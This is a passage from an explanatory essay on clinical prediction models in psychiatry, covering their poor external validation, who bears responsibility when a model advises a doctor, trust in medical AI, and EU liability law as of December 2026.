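The charge would matter less if models usually worked well in new places. Only 62 of the 308 models that Meehan and colleagues reviewed had been externally validated. For 49 of these, they could compare how well the model distinguished patients with the outcome from those without it, both where it was developed and elsewhere. Elsewhere, 38 models did worse and 11 did equally well or better, but only four of those 11 were tested on enough patients for the result to be reliable. Many of the 38 may still have been useful.

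Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, found something close to the invented Spanish case. Using data from 1,513 patients in five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, they tried to predict who would meet the criteria for remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on patients who met the criteria and its accuracy on those who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

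When they tested each model on the patients it was trained on, the average score was 0.72. They then used cross-validation, which trains a model on nine tenths of a trial's patients, tests it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every tenth has been used for testing. The average fell to 0.60. When they applied each model to the other four trials, it fell to 0.54, and only 3 of the 20 pairings did better than chance. Training on four trials together and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54.

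Some of these failures are unsurprising, since one trial enrolled teenagers and another older adults. But even among the other three trials, all of adults, only three of the six pairings beat chance, and that result did not hold consistently under other definitions of improvement. All five trials also used the same symptom scale and similar procedures, whereas ordinary clinics differ more from one another.

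In this study, Chekroud and colleagues mainly used the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful inputs, often to zero. Anyone can read the remaining weights, and He and colleagues count such models among the inherently interpretable ones. Chekroud's team also tried random forests, which are harder to read, and the results followed the same pattern. Following Rudin's advice to build readable models would therefore not have prevented the failure, although it might have made the causes easier to investigate.

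Other models have done better. In *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 28 models for mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders, all tested on outside data. The average AUC was 0.72, which is fair. But they would expect a further result to fall anywhere from 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.89, which is very good. A psychiatrist who knows only the average can't tell where in that range a model would fall at her own clinic. The average may also be too high, because Burghoorn and colleagues took the best-performing model for each outcome, and only two of the 28 studies they reviewed raised few concerns about method and applicability.

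The antidepressant studies in He and colleagues' 2026 review are just as uneven. One team's models were right in 70.1% of cases on average on the team's own data, but the only one it tested on other data was right in 61.3%. Another team's models explained between 41% and 45% of the variation in patients' symptoms in data from independent trials. The second team used penalised regression, the same family of readable methods that failed to carry over from one schizophrenia trial to the next.

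## Who is responsible when a model advises a psychiatrist?

All 15 experts expected machine learning to assist psychiatrists, not replace them, and all wanted physicians to have the final say. Their reasons were partly legal. P8 said that "the physician has to sign", and that the physician, not the algorithm, will prescribe the drug or admit the patient. According to Starke and colleagues, the experts found the physician's final say especially important because models make mistakes. A model may be biased, or somebody may have manipulated the inputs for a particular patient.

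A few of the same experts also argued that it may be ethically questionable to reserve a task for humans if an algorithm does it better, which is in some tension with the agreement. P8's remark is about who signs, and it doesn't show that physicians make better final decisions.

In radiology, physicians have already given up the final decision in some cases. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes an approved program that sorts chest X-rays. When it classes a scan as normal, it generates the report and no radiologist needs to look at the scan. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish X-rays, the program flagged 99.8% of the abnormal scans, but it did so by clearing only 36.4% of the normal ones and leaving the rest to radiologists. A typical psychiatric model, with an AUC of about 0.7, could be that safe only by referring nearly every patient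 to a psychiatrist.

### Answering for advice that a doctor can't check

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", which opens when a learning system causes harm and no person had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame. Because a physician signs the prescription, someone is always formally responsible, but signing doesn't give her any more knowledge or control.

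Suppose the antidepressant model gives a patient a 70% chance of improving on drug A and a 50% chance on drug B, but the psychiatrist would have chosen B. She can check that the patient's record is correct and that A is safe with the patient's other medicines. If the model is a black box, she can't follow the calculation, and she may not know whether the patients whose data the developers used resembled hers. If the patient gets worse, the psychiatrist is either responsible for following advice she could not assess or, if she prescribed B, on record as having ignored a recommendation.

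A doctor might be blamed for following a model or for overriding it. American doctors raised both possibilities in interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025). In early 2022, the team asked 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors from one health system in the Upper Midwest about invented cases, including a tool that flags patients at risk of suicide. One psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusts the machine and the patient dies by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". A family doctor asked whether a doctor would be liable if the tool flagged a patient, the doctor talked to him and judged that he was not acutely suicidal, and the patient then killed himself.

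These comments came from two different people, and the second was a question, so the interviews don't show that doctors generally expect blame whatever they do. Participants also disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. Another family doctor pointed out that a warning is useless without something to offer the patient. If a tool recommends counselling and the doctor has no counsellor available, she knows about a danger she can do little about.

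### When should a doctor overrule a model?

In Germany, Buhr, Fischer and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten psychiatrists, four philosophers and a computer scientist between September 2023 and September 2024 for *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Research and Practice*. One psychiatrist, a specialist in depression, reversed the usual worry by asking how to prevent "a nonsensical human intervention" when the AI's decision is better.

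A doctor can know only that a model is better on average. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will recover and is right for 80 out of 100. If a psychiatrist overrules it for ten patients chosen at random, she will typically correct two mistakes and make eight new ones, leaving 74 correct predictions. Overruling helps only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks. She may manage this if she has information that the model lacks, for example that her patient never took a drug that the record lists as a failed treatment.

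Giving doctors the final say protects patients only if doctors can tell good advice from bad, and the experiments with psychosis forecasts and antidepressant recommendations described earlier give little reason to think they can. The final say may also become harder to exercise. The family doctor who asked about the suicide warning worried that young doctors who train with a diagnostic tool might never learn to diagnose without it.

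Buhr and colleagues ask how accurate a system must be before psychiatrists are obliged to follow its recommendations, and whether they could then be responsible for disregarding them. If a psychiatrist had no right to decide against the model, her signature would mean little and it would be hard to blame her for a bad result. Responsibility would have to move to whoever made the model's advice binding.

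### Teaching doctors and trusting examiners

As a first remedy, the experts again unanimously proposed teaching medical students some computer science. P5 thought this would be easy and that within ten years doctors ought to have a rough idea of what ML can do and how it goes wrong. Several others acknowledged that students already have a lot to learn.

Basic teaching would help a psychiatrist ask who was in the training data, whether anyone outside the development team had tested the model, and how often it was wrong. It would not let her check a particular output from a black box. P5 also expected ML to develop so fast that in a few years even doctors who like technology would not be able to keep up. They would then use models as they use other medical devices, without thinking about how they work.

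The EU has relaxed its demand for such teaching. The AI Act, its main law on the subject, originally required organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this, so that they need only take measures to support AI literacy. Its preamble gives the burden on smaller enterprises as one reason.

P1 thought that no amount of teaching would be enough, because it is unrealistic to expect every doctor to become a "medical informatician". P1 proposed that a committee of experts examine each system in detail and make a recommendation, and that the "half-experts" who use the system trust the committee. P1 called this "the only feasible approach" and said the alternative was not to use such systems at all.

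P4 refused to rely on this kind of trust. The two experts disagree about whether someone else's examination of a model can replace reasons for its recommendations. A committee can tell a patient that a model works for most people like her, but P4 would also want to know why the model recommends this drug for her, which is information a certificate doesn't provide.

P1's proposal also depends on how well the committee examines models. If P13 is right that many external validations are not really independent, a committee that relied on published tests would pass on their faults to every doctor who trusted it. To avoid this, the committee would need the authority to demand new tests and the money to pay for them. If it approved a bad model, a physician who followed the model's advice would still have signed the prescription.

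### Is a model something people can trust?

Starke and three co-authors had already defended trust in medical AI in *Intentional machines* (2021). They argue that a person who knows everything has no need to trust, so trust makes sense only when someone has incomplete knowledge and runs a risk, as patients and doctors do when they use medical AI.

The paper divides trust into three parts: reliability, competence and intentions. A model may do well on one and badly on another. Reliability means whether something will work without breaking down. The paper illustrates the other two with the example of Billy and a chainsaw. If Billy is four years old, people don't trust him with it because he is incompetent. If he is a forty-year-old lumberjack in a rage, they doubt his intentions, although he may be very good with it. For the antidepressant model, a doctor would ask whether the software crashes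 or loses data (reliability), how often its predictions are right (competence), and whether the company that paid for it also sells one of the drugs it recommends (intentions).

The third question is the controversial one, because it seems to assume that a model has intentions. Starke and his co-authors borrow an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Some Berlin apartment houses once had a key that a tenant could remove only after pushing it through the lock and locking the door again from the other side. The landlord's wish for a locked door was built into the key. They argue that, in the same weak sense, an AI system carries the intentions of the people and institutions around it, though it develops none of its own.

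In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), Joshua Hatherley argues that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. He holds that trust requires the trusted party to have a certain kind of motivation, such as goodwill, and that AI systems have no motivations. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt had likewise called trust in AI a "category error". Starke and colleagues reply that people commonly speak of trusting bridges, governments and health systems, and that not every theory of trust demands goodwill. In *Medical AI* (2023), Mainz also objects that Hatherley's conclusion doesn't follow from every philosophical account of trust.

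The reply from ordinary language is weak, because someone who "trusts" a bridge may mean only that she expects it to hold. But Hatherley's objection has a limited effect on Starke's practical advice, because a doctor who prefers to say "rely" should still ask whether the model works and who profits from it.

The disagreement matters more for responsibility. According to Mainz, Hatherley holds that trust creates moral obligations, so a clinician ought to do what a patient has entrusted to her. A model can't have such obligations. Starke's account doesn't require it to, because the intentions he finds in a model come from people. Similarly, a tenant harmed by the Berlin key would complain to the landlord or the locksmith. On either view, somebody must still decide how to divide responsibility for a harmful recommendation among the developer, the examiners, the hospital and the doctor, which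 Starke and his colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

### Stigma and power

The patient bears the consequences no matter who is held responsible. P2's worry about labels that nobody can justify is partly that patients could not challenge them. If a psychiatrist diagnoses mania because a woman has barely slept for a week, she can answer that she has a newborn baby. If the diagnosis comes from a black box, she is given no reason that she could dispute. A second opinion may not help, because another psychiatrist who uses the same model will get the same result.

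Buhr and colleagues interviewed a depression specialist who feared that AI would increase diagnoses until "there will be no normal people left". The specialist said that healthy people who enter early detection programmes always turn out to have something unusual. Doctors then define them as sick but have no useful treatment to offer, which leaves these people extremely afraid. This could happen even with a perfect explanation of the model's output.

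P3 said it was a basic law of psychotherapy that no treatment, "be it conversation, medication or algorithm", may leave the patient powerless. Psychiatrists already have more power than their patients, and P3 feared that large programs would replace this imbalance with one between algorithm and patient, which would be "no better".

One family doctor in the Stroud study gave an example of how this might begin, though the doctor meant it as a benefit. According to the doctor, showing patients that "the computer" has flagged a possible more serious problem can help persuade those who doubt they need more tests or a different medicine. This may well be good for a patient who needs the tests. But if she asks for reasons and her doctor can't explain the computer's output, it puts pressure on her without giving her anything she can question. Leaving the final decision to the physician doesn't prevent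 this, since the physician is the one using the output to persuade her.

### How a poor prognosis can confirm itself

P6 worried about how patients and physicians respond to predictions. Many, P6 said, don't think of predictions in statistical terms. They hear "a 30% chance of recovery" as "will not recover" and may stop considering things that could help. P6 called this a self-fulfilling prophecy and saw no framework for using predictions to open up possibilities instead.

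Starke and colleagues connect the remark to a principle that the sociologists William Thomas and Dorothy Swain Thomas formulated in 1928: situations people define as real are real in their consequences. They don't explain step by step how this could happen in a clinic, but an invented example can illustrate it.

1. A model gives 100 young people with a first psychosis a 30% chance of recovery. With an intensive programme of therapy and support, 50 of them would recover. With ordinary care, only 30 would.
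2. The programme has few places. The clinic gives them to patients with better forecasts, who seem more likely to benefit, and the 100 receive ordinary care.
3. Thirty of them recover.
4. The clinic compares the forecast with the outcome. The model predicted 30 recoveries and there were 30, so it appears to be exactly right.
5. The developers add these patients to the training data, and the next version of the model predicts poor outcomes for similar patients with even more evidence behind it.

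Twenty people who could have recovered did not, and the clinic's records don't show this because none of the 100 entered the programme. A test at another hospital might not reveal the problem either if doctors there ration treatment the same way. As with the asthma patients in the pneumonia model, the records reflect the care patients received as well as their illness.

Conversely, if a model predicts a high risk of suicide, the doctor arranges help and the patient survives, the prediction will look like a false alarm. So once doctors act on a model's predictions, its recorded accuracy is a poor guide to whether it helps patients. To find out, researchers would need a randomised trial like the one of PETRUSHKA.

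P6 warned of this danger but gave no case in which it had occurred. If it did occur, the physician's responsibility would offer little protection, because people usually ask who is to blame after something has visibly gone wrong, and here the physician, the developer and perhaps even the patient would believe the model had been right.

### The law in December 2026

European law doesn't yet settle who is responsible for a model's advice. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to tell users how to interpret the outputs, and to design the systems so that a person can oversee them and override an output. These requirements start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Such products include medical devices, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *EU AI Act next level applies as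 of 2 August 2026*. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions covers only a separate list of uses, so it doesn't extend to a psychiatric tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The transparency rules in force since 2 August 2026 cover other matters, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It will let a patient injured by a defective model claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and it counts medically recognised psychological harm as injury. Whether the psychiatrist was also at fault depends on national law. Neither the Act nor the directive applies directly in Switzerland, which is outside the EU.
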